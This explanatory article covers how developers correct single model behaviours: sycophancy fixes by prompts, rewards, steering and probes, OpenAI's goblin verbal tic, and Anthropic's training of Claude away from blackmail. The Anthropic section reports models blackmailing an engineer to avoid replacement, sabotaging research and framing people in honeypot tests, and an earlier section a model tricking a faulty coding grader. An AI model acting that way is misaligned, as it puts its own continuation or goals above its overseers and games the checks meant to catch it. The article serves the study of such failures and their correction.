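# Correcting specific behaviours of AI models by hand and by automated methods

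## What it means to correct one behaviour of a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can behave well overall but have one habit its developers do not want, such as flattering users, overusing a phrase or resorting to blackmail in a test. A correction is a change to the model or its instructions that aims to alter that one behaviour. Developers need the model's other behaviour to stay the same, because the same model also writes code and answers medical questions, and a change that helps with one task can do harm in another.

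A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a training algorithm sets by working through large amounts of text, so there is no line of code to delete when a behaviour needs correcting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals rate them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

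OpenAI wrote that account after a hurried correction. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. The prompt change was quick but only reduced the problem. The rollback discarded the whole update, including work on memory and fresher data, to remove one behaviour.

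### Who chooses, and what changes

Corrections are usually called "manual" or "automated", but these labels combine two questions, who chooses the intervention and what it changes. The chooser can be a person, an algorithm that works from data or a score, or an AI agent that proposes and runs its own experiments. The intervention can change the prompt, the training data or reward, the weights, or the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) divides methods in nearly the same way, with fine-tuning altering weights, prompting altering the input, and steering altering activations while the model runs. Training and direct weight edits both change the weights. In training, the developer supplies examples or rewards and the training algorithm determines how the weights change,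 whereas a weight edit is a calculated change to particular parameters.

Sycophancy can serve as the example at all four places. At the prompt, a correction made by hand is a written instruction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two examples. The milder one asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and the assertive one tells it not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested an accuracy-first prompt on eight current models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Replies also grew colder. On a separate set of scenarios, the rate at which Gemini ignored or distorted what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5%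 to 41.8%. A third prompt, which the researchers tuned by hand to keep some warmth, brought Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% with no rise in coldness. They tuned it against their own scoring rules and present it as a reference point, not a recommended fix.

An algorithm can also write the prompt. *GEPA* (2025) describes a general search for better prompts that starts from a pool containing only the existing one. In each round, the search either revises a candidate prompt using written records of how it performed, or merges two candidates. It tests the result on a small batch of examples, then on a larger set only if the small batch shows an improvement. To use such a search against sycophancy, a developer would supply the conversations and a scoring method.

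People at OpenAI choose the reward signals used in training and how much each one counts. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing the mix of signals would be a correction by hand, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised work of this kind on both training techniques and system prompts. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) automates part of the choice by using a classifier to score how sycophantic a response is and including that score in the reward. The paper tested this by generating N responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Increasing N led to more sycophancy under the ordinary reward but less under the modified one.

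Researchers disagree about how far training can reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, with gains in truthful answers of 31.9% to 46.4% over the sycophantic condition. A year later, Pulipaka and colleagues hold that nobody has established a training-stage fix, since even carefully filtered data can produce sycophancy.

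Activations call for a formula. Steering adds a scaled vector to the activations h at some layer of the model:

h′ = h + αv

v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

The number α sets the strength and the sign. Since v points towards the behaviour, a negative α should reduce it. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, computed such a vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They compared it with the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge vectors, which they picked by name from an existing library. Each library vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and its activations as the default assistant. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the agreeing answer on questions where the user first states an opinion. On average, the three role vectors reduced this preference 68%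 as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much on Qwen 3 32B.

A role's name did not consistently predict its effect on sycophancy. Roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase it. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen only steering away from those roles reduced it.

Another way to find v is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. It typically has the form p = σ(w·h + b), where σ converts the result into a probability, and w and b are learned from labelled examples. The vector w is a direction, so it can be used as v. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes on two small models to detect when a model drops a correct answer because the user doubts it. On Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream, the running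 total of activations that passes from layer to layer, reached 99.6% accuracy. Steering there did not help, as the model abandoned 41.2% of its correct answers, compared with 40.7% without steering. Steering a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, lowered the figure to 34.4%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, warn more generally that a probe can detect a property that the model does not use.

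A single direction may also mix several concepts. The sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers attach to a frozen model, breaks activations into many simpler parts. It encodes them and then decodes them again:

a = φ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = aW_dec + b_dec

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and the autoencoder learns W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h, and the second penalises activity in a, so that only a few entries are active for any given text. The list a is typically 16 to 128 times as long as h. Each entry is a feature, which often matches a recognisable concept, and the matching row of W_dec gives its direction, which is used as v to steer the model. A person can read the features and pick one that seems to concern flattery, or an algorithm can rank them all by how differently they respond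 to sycophantic and honest answers. Zhang and colleagues note that small reconstruction errors can accumulate and make the model deviate from its normal behaviour.

The last option is to change the model's weights. A developer could make the Skeptic correction permanent by hand, by adding αv to a constant term in the chosen layer. The arithmetic is the same as in steering, but every copy of the model now includes the change. An algorithm can instead choose which weights to change. Zhang and colleagues describe scores based on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when a given weight changes. Further training can then update only the top-ranked weights. Another algorithm, the closed-form update, computes the new values in one step without training.

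AI agents can also make the choices, up to designing whole training runs. In practice, a correction nearly always combines human and automated choices. In the study by Kelkar and colleagues, people chose the roles and the benchmark, an existing library supplied the vectors, a selection rule determined α, and an AI reviewer graded a check on factual answers.

### Reliability, scalability and auditability

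A reliable correction succeeds on its target, keeps succeeding on held-out tests (those that played no part in designing or selecting it), lasts over time and has few side effects. A correction can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Genadi and colleagues found their attention-head directions with one set of questions and then tried them on two others. On Gemma, the rate of abandoned answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on the first of these and only from 52.4% to 51.5% on the second. Failures can also appear later in a conversation. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply, where a one-question test would have missed them. A correction can also stop working in a later version of the model. The reward signal that had restrained GPT-4o stopped doing so when OpenAI added other reward signals.

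Scalability covers how much work each correction takes and whether a model can hold many corrections at once. Ready-made vectors remove the need for the 2,000 labelled pairs, but someone must still set the strength for each model. Kelkar and colleagues settled on an α of 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen. Less is known about combining many corrections, which Ostermann and colleagues call composability, and they note that researchers rarely measure it directly. OpenAI's update is a reason for caution, since its components had each looked beneficial alone but may have produced the sycophancy in combination.

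A correction is auditable if other people can see what changed, why, and with what effect. Ostermann and colleagues do not include auditability among their eight proposed criteria, although their "usability" includes transparency during analysis. Anyone with a copy of a prompt can read it. A steering vector is a list of numbers, so an outsider with access to the model can rerun it but cannot understand it by reading it. People outside the company cannot see a change in reward weighting unless the company describes it. OpenAI conceded that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes for the April update. The effect of a correction is easier for others to check. Pulipaka and colleagues released their 500 scenarios, simulated user and automated judge so that anyone with access to a model can repeat the measurement.

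### Counting repairs and breakages

A success rate measured only on the questions a model used to fail does not show how many correct answers the correction breaks. In a hypothetical test of 300 questions, a model answers 200 correctly and fails 100. A correction repairs 20 of the failures but breaks 10 of the correct answers. A developer who looks only at the failures sees a 20% repair rate. Over the whole test, correct answers rise from 200 to 210, which raises accuracy from 66.7% to 70%.

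The net gain also depends on how common failures are. The hypothetical correction repairs 20% of failures and breaks 5% of correct answers, so if a share f of answers are failures, accuracy changes by 0.20f − 0.05(1 − f). Accuracy therefore improves only if more than one fifth of the answers were wrong to begin with. In ordinary use, where perhaps 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same correction would repair 10 and break about 47. A correction can therefore look better on a test set that consists mostly of failures than it would in ordinary use.

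A real net gain may have nothing to do with the chosen direction v. Any disturbance of a model's activations will change some answers, and some of those changes will repair failures by chance. Researchers can control for this by adding random vectors of the same length at the same place and counting the repaired and broken answers again. For example, suppose adding v gives a net gain of 10 answers. If random vectors on average repair 18 failures and break 9 correct answers, their net gain is 9, so the careful choice of v added only one answer. If they repair 6 and break 12, they have a net loss of 6, and v is 16 answers better than a random direction.

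Steering with random vectors can also reduce sycophancy. On Llama 3.2 3B, Genadi and colleagues cut the rate of abandoned answers from 51.7% to 25.0% by steering attention heads along the probe's direction, but a random direction in the same heads cut it to 42.7%, about a third of the improvement. On Gemma, the random direction raised the rate to 45.1%. Kelkar and colleagues tested ten random vectors, which had little effect on Gemma 2 27B. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered sycophancy on average, and their effects varied so widely that those of the hand-picked roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Part of the 98% result on Qwen may therefore come from steering the model in any direction.

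The same doubt applies to a result in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026). Steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations, with the largest reductions where the starting rate was highest, and the final rates fell into a fairly narrow range. The paper takes this as a sign that the steering vector suppresses deference to authority. But a vector that merely scrambled the answers would also reduce high rates the most and leave the final rates close together. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a random control and a count of broken answers.

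## How OpenAI corrected its models' goblin metaphors

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers on unrelated subjects. The habit did little harm, but it is a useful case because OpenAI traced it to a particular training reward and then made corrections in several places. The main source is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

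After GPT-5.1 launched in November, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include both words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so both words may still have been rare, and the company did not find the increases alarming at the time.

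An increase in how often a model uses a word does not by itself show a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. It proposes measuring both the share of replies that contain the expression and the share that use it unnecessarily at least once. If 12 replies in 1,000 mention a goblin, and only the 3 that answer questions about folklore need to, the first measure is 1.2% and the second is 0.9%. Software can compute the first, but someone has to judge each use in context for the second. OpenAI made such judgements later in its investigation, when it classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

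### From a word count to a reward

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* mentions users who met the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again and found that the creature words clustered in replies to people who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Selecting it gave the model a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who punctures pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of replies gives the relative frequency:

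(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Mentions per reply were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

That gap could have causes other than training. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI accepts that the prompt partly explained the quirk. But goblin metaphors seemed to become more common from one model release to the next, which made the company suspect that its personality training was amplifying them.

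OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how reward signals had scored answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

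The 76.2% is a share of datasets and does not measure how large the advantage was. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If the reward did not depend on the words and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same share would be even less likely to arise by chance. However, OpenAI singled out this signal because it looked unusual, and inspecting more signals makes it more likely that at least one will look unusual by chance.

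Comparing answers to the same task controls for subject matter but not for style. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and it may have earned a higher reward for the playfulness rather than the word. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the otherwise unchanged answer again would help separate the two, but OpenAI describes no such test. If the reward favours playfulness in general, it could produce a new verbal tic even after the creature metaphors are removed.

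Codex made the comparison faster, but people noticed the habit, chose the first two words to look for, and later chose the remedies.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was running with the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from replies without it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training both with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. If mentions doubled with the prompt, they also roughly doubled without it, from a much lower base. Such growth barely changes the ratio between the two rates, so the 78-fold gap probably came from the prompt itself or from earlier training, while the reward raised both rates.

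This kind of spread is possible because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely after one prompt can make them more likely after another. OpenAI adds a second route, through the training data, and describes the whole process as a five-step loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the answers that earn it happen to contain a distinctive tic. Training makes such answers more likely, so the tic appears more often in the model's rollouts, the answers it writes during training. Developers then reuse some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate these examples, including the goblins, which makes the tic even more common in its next rollouts.

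Once the tic is in the fine-tuning examples, a model can learn it from them even if the reward is removed. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward for comparison, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted a language model to answer varied questions and always include the word "Goblin", then fine-tuned the small models on the answers under one fixed system prompt. They then measured how often the small models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its replies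 under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Qwen did so in 56.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

How far a habit spread depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's average activations under each prompt with those under its default persona, the assistant it plays when it has no system prompt. They tested 15 prompts and four behaviours, including sycophancy and cheating on coding tests. The further a prompt's activations were from the default, the more the behaviour was limited to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 on Qwen and 0.59 on Llama.

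When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt. The goblin rate there was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts. This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation, in which a reward for one unusual personality spreads directly to all the others. But if a model had first learned the goblin habit with no system prompt, later training under a persona prompt left a gap of 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first round, averaged over three such prompts. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. However, a first round on goblins also helped sycophancy, a different habit, spread beyond its own training prompt, reducing its gap from 20.7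 points to 7.4.

One step in OpenAI's loop could work the same way. If goblin answers from the Nerdy training became examples for ordinary conversation, the model would have learned the habit in its default persona too. The parallel is loose, since Zhao and colleagues taught small models to mention goblins by direct imitation, whereas OpenAI's models first picked up the habit from a reward.

### Four corrections

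OpenAI made four changes, and people chose all of them.

| Correction | What it changes | When it acts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | The system prompts on offer in ChatGPT | As soon as the option goes | Bring the option back |
| Remove the reward that favoured creatures | The scoring of answers in reinforcement learning | In models that train without it | Restore the reward and train again |
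| Filter creature words from the data | The examples that a model learns from | In models that train on the filtered data | Restore the examples and train again |
| Add a line to the Codex developer prompt | The text that the model reads before a task | When a session starts with the new prompt | Delete the line |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. If its former users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI credits the retirement with a drop in mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models in ChatGPT at the time. However, people who liked the personality lost all of it because of one habit, and the retirement did not change the models' weights. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

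Removing the reward and filtering the data act closer to the cause, but they help only models that have not yet gone through the relevant training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source. Filtering by word also risks removing good examples, and OpenAI does not explain how the filter treated legitimate mentions of goblins. Wu and colleagues point out that a list of banned words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgement.

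OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5 and gives no goblin count for a model trained entirely without the reward. OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). A goblin count for the newer models would test the two training corrections, but Wu and colleagues, who searched for evidence up to 1 October, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the latest releases.

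Zhao and colleagues tried a correction that needs no list of words. During fine-tuning they added a penalty for any change in how the model answers when it has no system prompt:

loss = task loss + KL(original model ‖ new model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the two models' answers without a system prompt. The penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% on Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% on Llama, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A person chooses which persona to protect, and the training algorithm adjusts the model.

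A version of the penalty also worked in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on coding problems with a faulty grader that it could trick into passing wrong solutions. After ordinary training, Qwen tricked the grader in 49.8% of its answers, and in 53.6% even when the system prompt forbade it. With the penalty, it did so in at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before any training. However, the method preserves the starting model's default behaviour. It might have confined the goblin metaphors to the Nerdy personality if OpenAI had used it early enough, but it would not remove them from a model that already used them by default.

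### The line in the Codex prompt

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The model's training was already under way or finished, so the company added an instruction to the developer prompt. Codex's instructions are public, and outsiders found the line before OpenAI had explained it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April. It bans any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction twice in the same prompt.

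The correction is easy to reverse. OpenAI published a short command that copies the GPT-5.5 instructions from a file on the user's computer, removes every line containing the word "goblins", including both copies of the ban, and starts Codex with the remainder. Neither the ban nor its removal changes the model's weights, so the tendency remains, and the prompt only discourages the model from acting on it.

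The instruction also affects only the product that contains it. Gizmodo describes chat logs from a Google employee who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a separate agent program, in which one agent used "goblin" several times in a day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was one of the reasons for the instruction. A week after OpenAI's explanation, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) listed phrases such as "the filesystem goblin" from a long ChatGPT conversation about a slide presentation. OpenAI's account mentions the instruction only for Codex, and one conversation cannot show how common the problem still was.

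OpenAI gives no measured effect for the line, not even a count of goblins with and without it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's attempt to measure the effect by asking GPT models single questions for about an hour, some with the Codex prompt and some with no system prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, no model answered "goblin", with or without the ban, so the test cannot show whether the ban suppresses the habit. The post also quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, which had found the creature words in its own GPT-5.5 traffic with no ban in place. The goblins may appear only in longer or more varied conversations. A better test would run the same real Codex tasks with and without the line, and count both the unwanted creatures and any relevant ones that the model now avoids.

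Research on other behaviours gives some reason to expect a written instruction to partly suppress a trained tendency. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, which had accepted none of the harmful requests in their test, until it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced the acceptance rate to 26.2%. The model was small, so larger ones may respond differently.

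### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had also started by changing the prompt a year earlier, when GPT-4o became sycophantic, but it needed that change for only a day or two, until it had restored the previous model. It could do this because the faulty update was only days old and the version before it gave what OpenAI called more balanced responses. The goblin metaphors, however, had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1, so going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have lost the newer model's abilities and still left some of the metaphors.

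In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's usual offline tests had looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went by the users' response and released it. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. With GPT-5.5, employees' impressions did lead OpenAI to correct a fault, though a far less serious one, by adding a line to the prompt.

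In its first post about GPT-4o, OpenAI also said it planned to give users more control, in part by letting them choose from several default personalities. It reasoned that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT later offered Nerdy as one of these personalities, and the reward OpenAI built for it was the one that favoured goblins.

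## How Anthropic trained Claude out of blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, needed to correct Claude's tendency to blackmail people, which it was measuring in invented situations. In the best known of these, Claude handles email for a fictional company. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, some emails imply that a new AI system will soon replace the model, and others imply that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that in some versions other employees have already tried and failed to talk the person in charge out of the replacement, so persuasion looks hopeless.

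*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the correction. A shorter version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. Most of the experiments used a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, and three "honeypots", which are tests that give a model an easy opportunity to misbehave. The first gives it a chance to blackmail someone, the second to sabotage research, and the third to frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

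The transcripts show that the models often recognised the ethical problem. In one, a model whose goal is to serve American interests reasons that it could not do so if it were shut down. It calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then decides that the stakes justify it.

### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic considered whether its rewards had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, either in safety training or in training for other abilities, or whether its safety training had left a gap. Kutasov and colleagues now think a gap is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas the honeypots give the model tools and let it act alone. They argue that in a situation safety training did not cover, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text. That text includes science fiction about AIs that turn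 on people, and the model may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

This explanation fits well with a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The good conduct Anthropic had trained seemed partly tied to the character called Claude. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas a harmful reward in that training should have raised it.

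The rest of the evidence is less direct. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, as one would expect if the old data had a gap. But better data might also reduce misbehaviour caused by another part of training.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic first tried the most obvious correction, training on situations like the honeypots. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The model then responded to them, and another language model judged the transcripts and removed those in which the model chose the unethical option. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right decision in a situation very similar to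 the test.

Filtering with Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

Anthropic then added an instruction to the system prompt while the model was answering the scenarios, and removed it before training the model on those answers. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Because the instruction was absent during training, the model learned to give such answers without it. The rate of misbehaviour fell to about 3%, then to about 1% when Anthropic enlarged the dataset to about 85 million tokens.

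In two sample answers, the AI makes the right choice, but only the answer written with the hidden instruction gives much space to the reasons. In the one written without it, an AI that inspects fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a competitor. It declines, but spends most of its answer on the competitor's safety record and its own goals. In the one written with the instruction, an AI has a chance to falsify performance data. It explains why this would be deceptive, plans to document the unfair way it is being judged, and looks for a proper channel to object.

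Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The amount of data does not explain the result, since they found much the same after cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the user sees, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode. However, the hidden instruction may also have made the answers more cautious and more deferential to people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

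### Difficult advice

In the other dataset, which Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice", a user faces the dilemma instead of Claude. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude what to do.

In one randomly chosen example, the user is responsible for the cybersecurity of a power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because people who know the grid and are accountable for it should make that decision. It suggests allowing automatic responses when they are easy to reverse, keeping human approval for anything that might interrupt the supply, and speeding up the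 approval process. Nobody in the example threatens to shut Claude down, and Claude has no opportunity to blackmail anyone.

Three million tokens of such conversations did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The recipe has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into sections that different prompts can address.
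2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude turn each scenario into a prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by making the user sound more like a real person.
5. Generate an answer with a hidden instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

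Anthropic used Sonnet 4 for the drafting because its larger model, Opus 4, was more prone to the behaviour the data was meant to correct. To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left out one step at a time and trained a new model on the resulting data.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour, average of three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good conduct | 15% |
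| Test-like scenarios, answered under a hidden instruction | about 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

Skipping the step that improved the prompts made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit. Moving the dilemma from the AI to the user therefore did little by itself, and most of the gain came from the content of the answers. Oddly, a hidden instruction brought the rate down to 3% with test-like scenarios but only to 19% with the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues do not explain this. The test-like dataset was about ten times larger and much closer to the test, so the content of each answer may have mattered less.

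A Google DeepMind team found the same step important when it adapted the recipe to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. The team advises developers with a limited budget to save their best model for criticising and rewriting, because even a rewrite of a bad answer can be better than the same model's single attempt. The team's advice-style conversations improved results on all four of its safety tests, which included long conversations and tasks with tools, and general abilities stayed mostly level.

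The Google DeepMind team also ran into a side effect when it wrote examples to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each example looked reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool in which a language model searches batches of training data for patterns that occur too often. When the team filtered out answers that open by validating the user's emotions, such openings fell modestly, from 26% of the model's replies to 20%. The model's score on a test about endorsing delusions hardly changed, so the team would not have found the habit with that test.

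### Why a low score can hide a problem

A model can do well on the honeypots because it behaves better in general, or because it has learned how to respond to honeypots. To find out which, Anthropic used an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. The models trained on test-like scenarios did not improve on this audit, even with 85 million tokens of training data. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

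Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. The only ones it trained on any of the test-like scenarios were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

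Training on scenarios close to the test fails to generalise, and it also makes the test less useful for detecting problems. Before the training, a high blackmail rate alerted Anthropic to a wider problem. Afterwards, the rate was low even though much of the problem remained. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for its models from Haiku 4.5 onwards. These scores are weaker evidence about Haiku 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios, than about later models, which had not.

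Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). A test for such a fault covers nearly all of it, so a model that passes has little left to correct. Blackmail in a honeypot, however, is one example of a broader fault, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a goal. A developer has to determine whether a fault is narrow or broad before choosing a correction, and a single test is not enough to determine this.

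The difficult advice dataset was not entirely independent of the test either. The instructions for generating it began by telling a model that Anthropic was worried Claude might take extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores. None of the advice conversations resembled the honeypots, but the researchers used honeypot scores to help select the correction, so the honeypots are not strictly a held-out test, and the automated audit is better evidence.

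### Teaching the constitution through documents

If the model was relying on expectations from its original training text, adding better text might change those expectations. Anthropic tested this by training on documents written by a language model, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and stories. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were fiction about AIs that behave well.

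To produce the constitution documents, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each subtype. A new copy of Claude then revised every document, and a final step scored them and removed those that did not fit the constitution. Claude's instructions were to vary the documents, include some that criticise the constitution, and avoid names that it used too often, such as Chen and Sarah.

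Training on a large set of documents that emphasised positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% baseline differs from the 22% in the earlier experiments because both the model and the measure were different. The 22% is an average over three honeypots for Sonnet 4, which had already gone through Anthropic's safety training. The 65% is for blackmail alone, in a base model (one before post-training) that had received only some generic chat training. The document-trained model received the same chat training. Its 19% therefore cannot be compared with the 15% or the 3% for Sonnet 4, and is unrelated to the 19% for difficult advice without the rewrite.

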